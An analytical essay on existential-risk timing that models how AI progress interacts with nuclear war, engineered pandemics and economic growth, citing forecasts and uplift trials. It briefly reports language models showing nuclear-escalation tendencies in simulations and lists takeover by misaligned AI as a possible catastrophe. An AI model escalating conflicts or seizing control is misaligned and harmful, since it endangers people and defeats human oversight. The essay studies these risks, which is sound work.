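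Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures, and AI might also help a country hide its weapons better. But even if a government's generals are wrong to think that an enemy may soon be able to destroy their missiles, that belief gives them a reason to keep the missiles ready to fire and to treat an ambiguous warning as a real attack.

Countermeasures also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into ten years, a submarine that took eleven years to build would face weapons more than a century ahead of those its designers knew. This example exaggerates the problem for some defences,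 because better software and decoys could arrive sooner, but such delays are a good reason to worry about the speed of change as well as its direction.

A country that expected to lose its deterrent, or to fall permanently behind, might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading AI countries are the United States and China. In the earlier example, if an attack had only a 50 percent chance of success and failure was as bad as domination, war would be worth 15 instead of 30. The country falling behind would then attack only if it thought domination was more than 85 percent likely.

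These reasons would weaken if one country's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Governments have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The risk of preventive war therefore seems low today and is probably highest shortly before superintelligence, when leaders would believe in the threat but might still think they could stop it. An AI race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

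### AI in command and warning systems

AI could give leaders bad advice, or leave them too little time to check it, and so cause a nuclear war that none of them wanted. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a weaker country that feared a sudden attack might want something similar.

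*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government might therefore choose automation because of the same loss of control that makes it dangerous.

Suppose that a nuclear power receives one false alarm every ten years and that its officers recognise 99.9 percent of them in time. If every alarm they fail to recognise leads to a launch, the chance of an accidental launch is 0.01 percent a year. If AI halved the number of false alarms but left officers so little time, or made them trust the machine so much, that they recognised only 99 percent, the chance would rise to 0.05 percent. If AI halved the number of false alarms and helped officers recognise 99.99 percent, the chance would fall to 0.0005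 percent. The numbers are invented, but the effect of AI on accidents depends mostly on whether people use the time it saves to check the warning or to respond faster.

AI systems can also have weaknesses that better calculation doesn't fix. They learn partly from human data, which includes human biases, and an enemy might manipulate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests for such tendencies more systematically, covering escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, and arms control. Simulations are weak evidence about how a government would use these systems, but they are enough to show that a more capable adviser isn't necessarily more cautious.

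### What studies have found about AI and biological weapons

Researchers have better evidence about biology, because they can measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could benefit from AI models' knowledge. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores to compare. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't getting the most out of them.

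Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, warned of a large gap between describing a dangerous procedure and carrying it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this gap, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers turned off the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

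Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

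The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists within two months. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models are now much better and people have more practice using them. It also tested only beginners working alone. Trained biologists and government laboratories already have the manual skills and could benefit more from expert advice.

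Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five of the report's case studies involved research that could have aided the development of biological weapons, and the company banned accounts in response. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling" and attributed the activity to state-sponsored weapons developers. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. The cases are evidence of interest in such weapons, but they don't show how much AI would have helped or how many similar users other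 companies missed.

AI helps defenders too. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher observes that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help make a weapon. But defence takes longer. After AI has helped design a vaccine, people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Defences that exist before an attack are therefore worth much more than the ability to design them afterwards.

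In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of such defences, now that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. A country that can respond quickly to outbreaks may also deter attackers, who would expect to achieve less. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while giving defenders better tools. If that worked, the same progress in AI could lower the biological risk instead of raising it.

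### From epidemics to existential risk

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. o3 had already beaten most individual virologists on such questions, so at least part of this condition was not far off.

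Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least. After participants learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It would rise to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

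GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attacks by individuals. It assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack.

| Study | Event | Yearly risk before the change | Yearly risk if AI helps more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
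| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |

None of these figures is an estimate of λ, because almost all such epidemics would leave humanity and its institutions intact. GovAI's increase in risk corresponds to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the extra 0.85 percent chance of an epidemic gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or about one person in 6,000 in the world.

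The forecasts are more useful for judging how much AI might multiply the danger. If the risk of an existential pandemic rose fivefold, like the risk in the first row, Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics would rise from 0.034 to about 0.17 percent a year. The risk would rise less if AI mainly helped more people copy known viruses, which have never come close to ending humanity, but it could rise much more if AI helped trained biologists design worse ones.

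Even the fivefold increase could make a delay harmful on balance. A hazard of 0.17 percent is above the earlier break-even figure for a 5 percent launch risk (about 0.1 percent), so someone who estimates the launch risk at 5 percent should switch from delay to speed. The hazard is still below the break-even figure for a 10 percent launch risk (0.22 percent), so delay remains slightly better at that estimate.

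### How a changing hazard affects the cost of delay

When the annual hazard changes over time, how much a delay reduces the chance of survival depends on which years it adds. Five years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year reduce the chance of survival by 0.5 percent, while five years at 1 percent a year reduce it by 4.9 percent. An annual hazard of 1 percent is well above what the epidemic forecasts imply, but could be reasonable for a period with both widespread biological tools and a serious risk of war between nuclear powers.

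Suppose that dangerous AI capabilities are three years away and superintelligence will follow four years later. Suppose also that the annual risk is 0.1 percent before those capabilities exist and 1 percent afterwards. A delay adds years at the lower risk if it happens before the capabilities exist, and at the higher risk if it happens after.

| Plan | Years at 0.1% | Years at 1% | Chance of surviving until launch |
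| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 3 | 4 | 95.8% |
| Five-year delay before the dangerous capabilities | 8 | 4 | 95.3% |
| Five-year delay after them | 3 | 9 | 91.1% |

If superintelligence would carry a 20 percent launch risk without a delay, the early delay lowers total existential risk as long as it cuts the launch risk below 19.6 percent, while the late delay has to cut it below about 15.9 percent. The late delay may still be better, because safety research may be much more productive once people can study the real system.

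The early delay adds little risk only if it postpones the dangerous capabilities. A law that stopped companies from training larger models would not stop people from finding new uses for existing ones or copying them more cheaply. If the annual hazard began at 0.1 percent and grew by 30 percent a year during the delay, five years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.9 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if the hazard stayed constant. Governments could limit this loss by using those years to strengthen defences against pandemics.

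People who want to hurry through the dangerous period face a similar problem, because speed itself may increase the danger. Let v be the speed of AI progress, with v = 1 as the normal speed, and suppose that the yearly hazard is

λ = a + bv²

where a is the hazard from existing dangers and b measures the effect of rapid change. Squaring v means that doubling the speed more than doubles the disruption, as might happen if governments had too little time to understand one new weapon before the next appeared. If the remaining progress would take D years at normal speed, it takes D/v years at speed v, and the total exposure is approximately

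aD/v + bDv

Faster progress reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when v = √(a/b). If a and b are both 0.5 percent and D is four years, the exposure at normal speed is 4 percent. It rises to 5 percent if progress is twice or half as fast. A two-year pause followed by progress at double speed would reach superintelligence on the original date, but with an exposure of 6 percent.

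The formula simplifies Cotton-Barratt's view of slowdowns. He thinks a persistent slowdown in AI progress would reduce the risk of war, though he finds it hard to identify policies that would achieve one. He is more worried about temporary pauses, since progress might be more explosive after they end or if some countries keep working in secret. A well-timed pause could still help if leaders used it to agree on how to share power. Such an agreement would lower b in the formula.

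### Would superintelligence end the other existential risks?

This assumption is most plausible if one safe superintelligence arrives well ahead of any rival and people use it wisely. It could invent vaccines and ways to detect new viruses, and help countries design treaties whose compliance each side could verify. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AGI might make governments less likely to misread each other, while rapid economic growth could remove some of their reasons to fight. If AI systems could enforce agreements, a country might be able to promise credibly not to use its advantage, which would remove one of the main causes of preventive war.

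But alignment alone does not guarantee any of these benefits. An aligned superintelligence could still help a general plan an attack if its users wanted it to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover.

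Several countries or companies might also have superintelligence at about the same time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could stay far ahead, because rivals could steal its models or learn from their outputs. Each new system would add a risk of misalignment. If four groups each launched a system with an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 19 percent. The first safe system might reduce the later risks by helping to contain the others or make them safer, but its owners would need the power and permission to do so.

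Existing nuclear arsenals are another obstacle, because a superintelligence could explain how to dismantle every warhead safely, but the countries that own them would still have to agree. Disarming those countries by force would require the kind of first strike that might provoke a nuclear war. Biological defences depend less on agreement, since a country can vaccinate its own people without a rival's consent. This supports Beckstead's suggestion that safe AI might do more against biological weapons than against nuclear ones.

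Political institutions might also remain slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that legislation and public deliberation take time, especially in democracies, and that better AI can speed them up only so much. A superintelligence might negotiate a treaty in an afternoon that parliaments then spend years debating. It could act faster by bypassing parliaments, but only by taking power that people would reasonably fear losing.

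Finally, superintelligence could create weapons that do not yet exist. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* predicts that a government with powerful AI would have weapons and defences far beyond the current generation. If these advances helped attackers more than defenders, the hazard could be higher after a safe launch of superintelligence than before it.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the size of these remaining dangers. It starts from Metaculus forecasts of a 38 percent chance that a disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46 percent chance that such a disaster, if it happens, is due to an AI failure. Multiplying these gives 17 percent, and dividing by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26 percent chance of an AI-related disaster if AGI arrives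 by then. The essay then uses a tree of scenarios to estimate how many of these disasters would be existential. It arrives at a 5.7 percent existential risk from losing control of AGI and 6 percent from everything else related to AGI, including nuclear wars and pandemics that AI makes worse.

If this were right, keeping control of AGI would remove only about half of the existential risk that comes with it. But the near-equality is not strong evidence, because it depends on dozens of guesses about how the scenarios divide. It is also unclear whether forecasters of an "AI failure" meant to include a nuclear war that AI only partly caused.

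What matters for timing is how much of the hazard superintelligence removes. Let μ be the yearly hazard after a safe launch. If μ stays constant, launching a year later replaces a year at μ with a year at λ, so waiting improves the chance of surviving to any given later date when

−r′ / (1 − r) > λ − μ

The original condition is the special case in which μ is zero. If λ is 1 percent and superintelligence reduces it only to 0.6 percent, safety research has to raise the chance of a safe launch by just 0.4 percent a year for delay to be worthwhile. If the remaining danger lasts a fixed ten years after launch, while governments negotiate and build defences, those ten years follow any launch date, so the original condition still applies. If new weapons made μ larger than λ, waiting would improve the chance of surviving to that later date even if alignment research made no progress.

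## How would a war, a disaster or slower economic growth change the risk from AI?

Progress in AI can make wars and pandemics more or less likely, and wars and pandemics can also change the risk from AI. A nuclear war that humanity survived would affect when people build superintelligence, who builds it and how careful they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a catastrophe's effects on later politics and the safety of later technology might matter more than its immediate harm or its chance of causing extinction.

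On Ord's figures, nuclear war has only about a 0.001 percent chance per year of directly causing an existential catastrophe. But suppose a large nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would raise the risk from AI from 20 to 25 percent. Each year's chance of war would then reduce the chance of long-run survival by 0.05 percentage points through AI alone, about fifty times the direct risk. If the war instead made people more careful with AI, it could lower the risk from AI by just as much.

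### How a catastrophe could change the way people build AI

The most predictable effect is to delay AI. A war over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply of advanced chips. If alignment researchers kept working and the launch risk fell by 2 percent of its value each year, a ten-year delay would cut a 20 percent risk to about 16.3 percent. But a war would probably disrupt their work too. At half the normal pace, they would cut the risk only to about 18 percent. After a complete collapse, people would have to redevelop both AI and the methods for making it safe, so even a delay of centuries might not help.

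War would also damage the cooperation that makes a delay useful. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese argues that differential technological development and agreements between AI companies may depend on peaceful relations between the major powers. He recommends using peacetime to pursue strategies that need a lot of cooperation. Even without a war, a world suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try any technology that looked like a solution, and it would be harder to persuade people to be cautious.

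Military competition could increase the risk from AI. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile after a nuclear war, with stronger incentives to rush for powerful AI and less interest in pausing. A government that had just lost several cities might see superintelligence as its only protection against another attack.

A war could also change which country leads in AI. If it ruined the United States and its allies but spared China, or the reverse, the surviving power might have no close rival. Bostrom thinks the leading AI project should ideally be years ahead, so that it can slow down at the end and add safety measures. But a government with such a lead could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. If both powers were ruined, countries that had stayed out of the war might eventually build superintelligence with less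 experience of AI safety.

The survivors might be more cautious, because they would know that civilisation can collapse. They might even create a world government strong enough to control dangerous technology. This seems more likely after an accident, such as the escape of an engineered virus, than after a deliberate attack for which each side blames the other. Fear could also lead people to accept authoritarian rule. An authoritarian government might enforce a ban on AI more effectively, but it might punish researchers who reported problems with its own AI projects.

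### Why Bostrom found the sign unclear

In his 2014 talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom went through a list of broad goals and asked whether we should want more or less of each, ignoring how hard it would be to achieve. One was preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, by which he meant anything short of an existential catastrophe. He said that this looks good, but that it is very difficult to know whether its overall effect would be good or bad.

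He had doubts about small catastrophes because they might create an "immune response", in which people who have lived through one put better safeguards in place against larger ones. For catastrophes big enough to cause a collapse, he thought the answer depends on how likely civilisation is to recover, and on whether it would then be better at avoiding an existential catastrophe than it was before.

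A disaster could provoke an immune response, but people can also learn from events that kill nobody, such as the security incident before OpenAI's two-week pause. They can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. After a pandemic, governments might prepare for the same virus and neglect AI, or conclude that they need more powerful AI as soon as possible.

The effect on AI risk also depends on how a war is prevented. Bostrom was much more confident that international peace and cooperation are good. A treaty that prevents a war also gives governments practice at verifying each other's promises, which they would need for an agreement on AI. A missile shield might prevent the same war but worsen the rivalry. A particular peace treaty could therefore be clearly beneficial even if the effect of avoiding a war were unclear.

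### How much safer would AI have to become?

Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk if no other catastrophe comes first. Suppose also that a nuclear war would have a 5 percent chance of permanently ending civilisation's prospects, either by killing everyone or because the survivors never rebuilt. If a′ is the risk from AI after a recovery, preventing the war improves the chance of long-run survival when

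0.80 > 0.95 × (1 − a′)

This is true if a′ is above about 15.8 percent. The war would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk from AI just to make up for the chance that civilisation never recovered.

If the war left AI risk at 20 percent, long-run survival would fall from 80 to 76 percent. If rivalry between the survivors raised AI risk to 25 percent, survival would fall to about 71 percent. If greater caution halved AI risk to 10 percent, survival would rise to 85.5 percent. If the last two outcomes were equally likely, the expected AI risk would be 17.5 percent. That is above the threshold, so preventing the war would still be better for long-run survival, even though the possible fall in AI risk is larger than the possible rise.

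In general, if AI risk is a without the catastrophe and the catastrophe has a chance d of permanently ending civilisation's prospects, the catastrophe lowers the chance of long-run survival unless AI risk falls to (a − d)/(1 − d) or below. The table shows how large a fall this requires.

| AI risk without the catastrophe | 1% chance of no recovery | 5% chance | 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
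| 5% | 4.0% | 0% | impossible |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Whether a catastrophe would increase or reduce the overall long-run risk is least clear for people who are most pessimistic about AI. If the risk from AI is 90 percent and the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of no recovery, reducing AI risk by about half a percentage point would cancel the long-run harm. The catastrophe would have to make AI perfectly safe to do the same if the risk from AI is 5 percent.

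The chance of no recovery is also very uncertain. Even a catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of people would leave about 8 million survivors, who could use the remaining books and tools. But *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports an argument that they would probably regain agriculture and might not regain industry. China and Bengal seem to have had most of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution without having one, so industrialisation may have depended partly on luck. *Population After a Catastrophe* finds that the population would probably not recover fully after a major global catastrophe, and that the worlds that did recover would probably have very different values from ours. If these arguments raised the chance of no recovery to 20 percent or more, preventing the war would improve long-run survival in the main example unless the war made AI perfectly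 safe.

Recovering from a war could expose humanity to the same dangers twice. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a setback that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would then have to live through nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If rebuilding added a century at Ord's hazard for the known risks, about 3.5 percent of recovered civilisations would suffer an existential catastrophe before they reached superintelligence. The war would then have to cut AI risk to 12.7 percent instead of 15.8 percent. Natural disasters would add much less risk. The paper cites an estimate that puts the chance that they cause human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1 percent over a thousand years.

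### Why a possible long-run benefit would not justify a disaster

The comparison leaves out the deaths, injuries, hunger and grief that the war would cause. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history even if it had no effect on the distant future. The comparison also treats all futures in which humanity survives and keeps its potential as equally good.

These omissions matter far more than a small error in a′. The deaths would be nearly certain, while the benefit would depend on how unknown survivors might regulate a technology decades later, which no experiment could test in advance. The victims would not have agreed to die for that benefit. Many moral views forbid killing people for the benefit of others, or letting them die when one could easily save them, even when the benefit is much more certain.

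Governments can pursue the possible benefits of a disaster without one, by agreeing to slow AI development, funding safety research and learning from near misses. Any benefit of a war should therefore be compared with what people could achieve by these means in peacetime. Tolerating mass death for the sake of AI safety would also make governments and the public less willing to cooperate with people who work in the field.

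The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because people whose estimates of a′ were much too low would be the most likely to think a disaster useful. Uncertainty about the sign may affect how a funder compares nuclear work with AI safety work, but it does not justify causing a catastrophe or letting a preventable one happen.

### Would slower economic growth make AI safer?

Slower growth could also delay AI, without the destruction of a war. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that this might improve the chance of building "Friendly AI" (FAI), his term for a superintelligence with goals that are good for humanity. He thought that building one would require a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, so adding researchers would not speed it up much. He expected unfriendly AI to be easier to assemble from many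 separate pieces of work and to benefit more from computing power. A richer world could pay for more researchers and computers, but these would help unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky therefore preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy, since the effect would probably be tiny and many ways of doing it would be risky.

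In the comments, Wei Dai gave a numerical example. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work, of which people currently do 10 a year, and Friendly AI takes 2,000, of which they do 1 a year. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year with the economy, it arrives in about 35.

In both worlds, safety researchers finish 100 units before the deadline, because they always do a tenth as much work as everyone else. But there is less time in the growing world for something to change that ratio. Yudkowsky expected the movement that supported safety research to grow faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 10 percent a year regardless of the economy, researchers would complete all 2,000 units after about 56 years. They would finish in time in the stagnant world but about 20 years too late in the growing one. Another commenter pointed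 out that the movement might grow faster in a richer world, which would weaken the argument.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. He listed five claims that he thought the argument needed:

- whether AI is friendly matters more to the future than anything else
- AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has already begun
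- success depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable
- the main difficulty in finding that theory is the long series of insights it requires
- a 1 percent boost to the economy in one year noticeably changes how much AI work people do in parallel

He gave each of these five at most a 50 percent chance, and all five together less than 1 percent. He guessed that even if the argument was right, a 1 percent boost lasting one year would make the future only 0.002 percent worse. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives 0.00002 percent, which he thought other effects of growth would easily outweigh.

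Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He thought some of Christiano's steps were unnecessary or overlapped, and gave the rest odds between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour. If those judgements were independent, they would give the argument a probability of roughly 50 to 66 percent. This explains much of the disagreement about probability, but does not address Christiano's point that the effect would be small.

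Christiano's own case for growth is that speeding up *everything* would make no difference, so the effect of growth depends on which things speed up less than others. Faster growth helps people do most of what they are trying to do, such as improving education and government, but it doesn't make them age faster or bring asteroids sooner. He also expected wars and accidents to speed up by less than the economy. Suppose a major war has a 1 percent chance each year, however fast the economy grows. If growth brings superintelligence in 20 years instead of 40, the chance of a war before then falls from 33 to 18 percent. Christiano expected people at war to choose less safe AI, so fewer wars would mean less risk from AI.

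Both arguments depend on processes whose speed depends more on calendar time than on economic growth. Yudkowsky emphasised helpful ones, such as thinking through a difficult theory, and Christiano emphasised harmful ones, such as war and the loss of knowledge when people die. Christiano's example of war is weaker if rapid technological change itself makes war more likely. Yudkowsky's example has also become weaker, because Anthropic's experiment with AI agents suggests that researchers can do some alignment work in parallel, at least on failures they can measure.

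The cause of a slowdown also matters. One commenter observed that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technology with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence could outweigh the effect of growth. He and Wei Dai said the debate had made them question their conclusion, though neither gave it up.

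### An economic model in which growth reduces risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable conclusion about growth by treating existential risk mainly as a state risk. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk there. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite, faster progress improves survival even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, unless a permanent acceleration is large enough to make X finite. Permanent stagnation at a level with any hazard at all also makes catastrophe certain.

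This model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so they add a government that can give up some consumption to restrict dangerous technology. In their main example, the hazard is proportional to Ax², where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society allows itself. If technology doubles and society consumes everything it can, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its old level of consumption and gives up the rest for safety, x falls to one half and the hazard halves.

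A poor society has little consumption to spare, so it accepts new dangers. As it gets richer, further consumption adds less to wellbeing and people have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution. Long-run survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value in Jones's models, is greater than 1.

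They illustrate this with a γ of 1.5, 2 percent growth and a current hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and the chance of survival from today is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of exposure. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would halve cumulative risk and raise survival to about 81 percent, even if governments did not respond to the better prospects by becoming more careful.

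However, the launch of superintelligence is a transition risk, and their answer for such risks is much less clear. They let the yearly hazard from new technology grow with Ȧ^ζ. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk however fast inventions arrive, so faster progress doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed of progress makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

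A good government response can reverse this. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, once society has begun to restrict dangerous technology, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 5. But this result relies on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses can cover every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates the benefit where safety measures are like the protective equipment.

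They also give an example that resembles Yudkowsky's worry. Suppose that the hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² because safety improves only with time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Their favourable result therefore requires safety to keep up with progress, either because the same technology improves safety or because governments respond well. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure of policy could make slower progress safer, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

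Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if trying more new technologies at once makes each more dangerous. This fits the earlier example in which total exposure was lowest at a moderate speed of AI progress.

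The model's time scale makes it hard to apply to AI. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version, objected that the graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. Over the first hundred years, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. The 2024 example has the same problem, because most of its cumulative risk comes more than a century from now. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, the world will not have had time to become much richer and more careful.

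### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

Someone might still favour faster progress because it makes life better. Toby Ord examined this argument in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagined all future progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, arriving a year sooner. Whether this is good depends on how it affects the date humanity ends.

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, for instance by an asteroid or the death of the sun, advancing progress by a year means that humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains an extra year at the final, probably much higher, quality. But if humanity ends because it discovers a deadly technology, the discovery and the end also come a year sooner, so humanity skips a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to an album on which every song is better than the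 last. Skipping an early track brings the best ones sooner, but the listener hears one fewer good song.

Let p be the probability that the end moves forward with progress. Advancing progress always removes a year at the current quality of life, q, and adds a year at the final quality, Q, only if the date is fixed. It is therefore beneficial on average if

(1 − p) × Q > q

If life at the end would be ten times as good as it is now, p must be below 90 percent. Ord does not estimate p. On his 2020 figures, people cause nearly all of this century's existential risk, which suggests that p is high. But if humanity survives its own inventions, it might last until an external event ends it, which would lower p.

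This question differs from the one about total existential risk. In Ord's example of a deadly invention, extinction happens either way, so faster progress only shortens humanity's future. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, faster progress could still be beneficial if much of the danger accumulates with each year that people live with existing weapons, because humanity would reach safety sooner. That benefit largely disappears if most of the danger comes with each new invention.

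Ord concludes that the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot establish whether advancing progress is good overall, because it doesn't show whether progress also shortens humanity's future. He isn't arguing for stagnation, which could be worse for other reasons. He also notes that if advancing all progress were harmful but advancing some parts were good, advancing only the remaining parts would be even more harmful.

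If AGI is only a few years away, the composition of growth probably matters much more than its overall rate. One extra percentage point of growth for three years would make the world only about 3 percent richer. Even at the stage of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example when wealth reduces risk, that would eventually lower the hazard by only about 0.6 percent of its value. But the same growth could fund data centres that bring superintelligence closer, or vaccine factories and safety research that make its arrival less dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable if transformative AI could arrive soon.

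## Do short AI timelines make work on other existential risks less valuable?

If superintelligence arrives in a few years and ends most other dangers, a treaty against one of those dangers will protect people for only a few years. Suppose a nuclear conflict has a 0.5 percent chance of starting each year. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of at least one conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 percent. If it is 15 years away, the chance is only 7 percent, so a programme to prevent nuclear war has about a third as much danger to remove. Humanity would probably survive such a conflict. On Ord's figures, the yearly chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe is about 500 times smaller than the 0.5 percent assumed here, but it adds up over the years in much the same way.

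A shorter wait also leaves less time for safety research, and preventing a pandemic does little lasting good if AI ends humanity soon afterwards. Suppose the wait shrinks from 50 years to 15 and the launch risk rises from 10 to 30 percent as a result. At Ord's hazard rate for the known risks, eliminating all of them until the launch would raise the chance of long-run survival by 1.6 percentage points with the 50-year wait and 0.4 with the 15-year wait.

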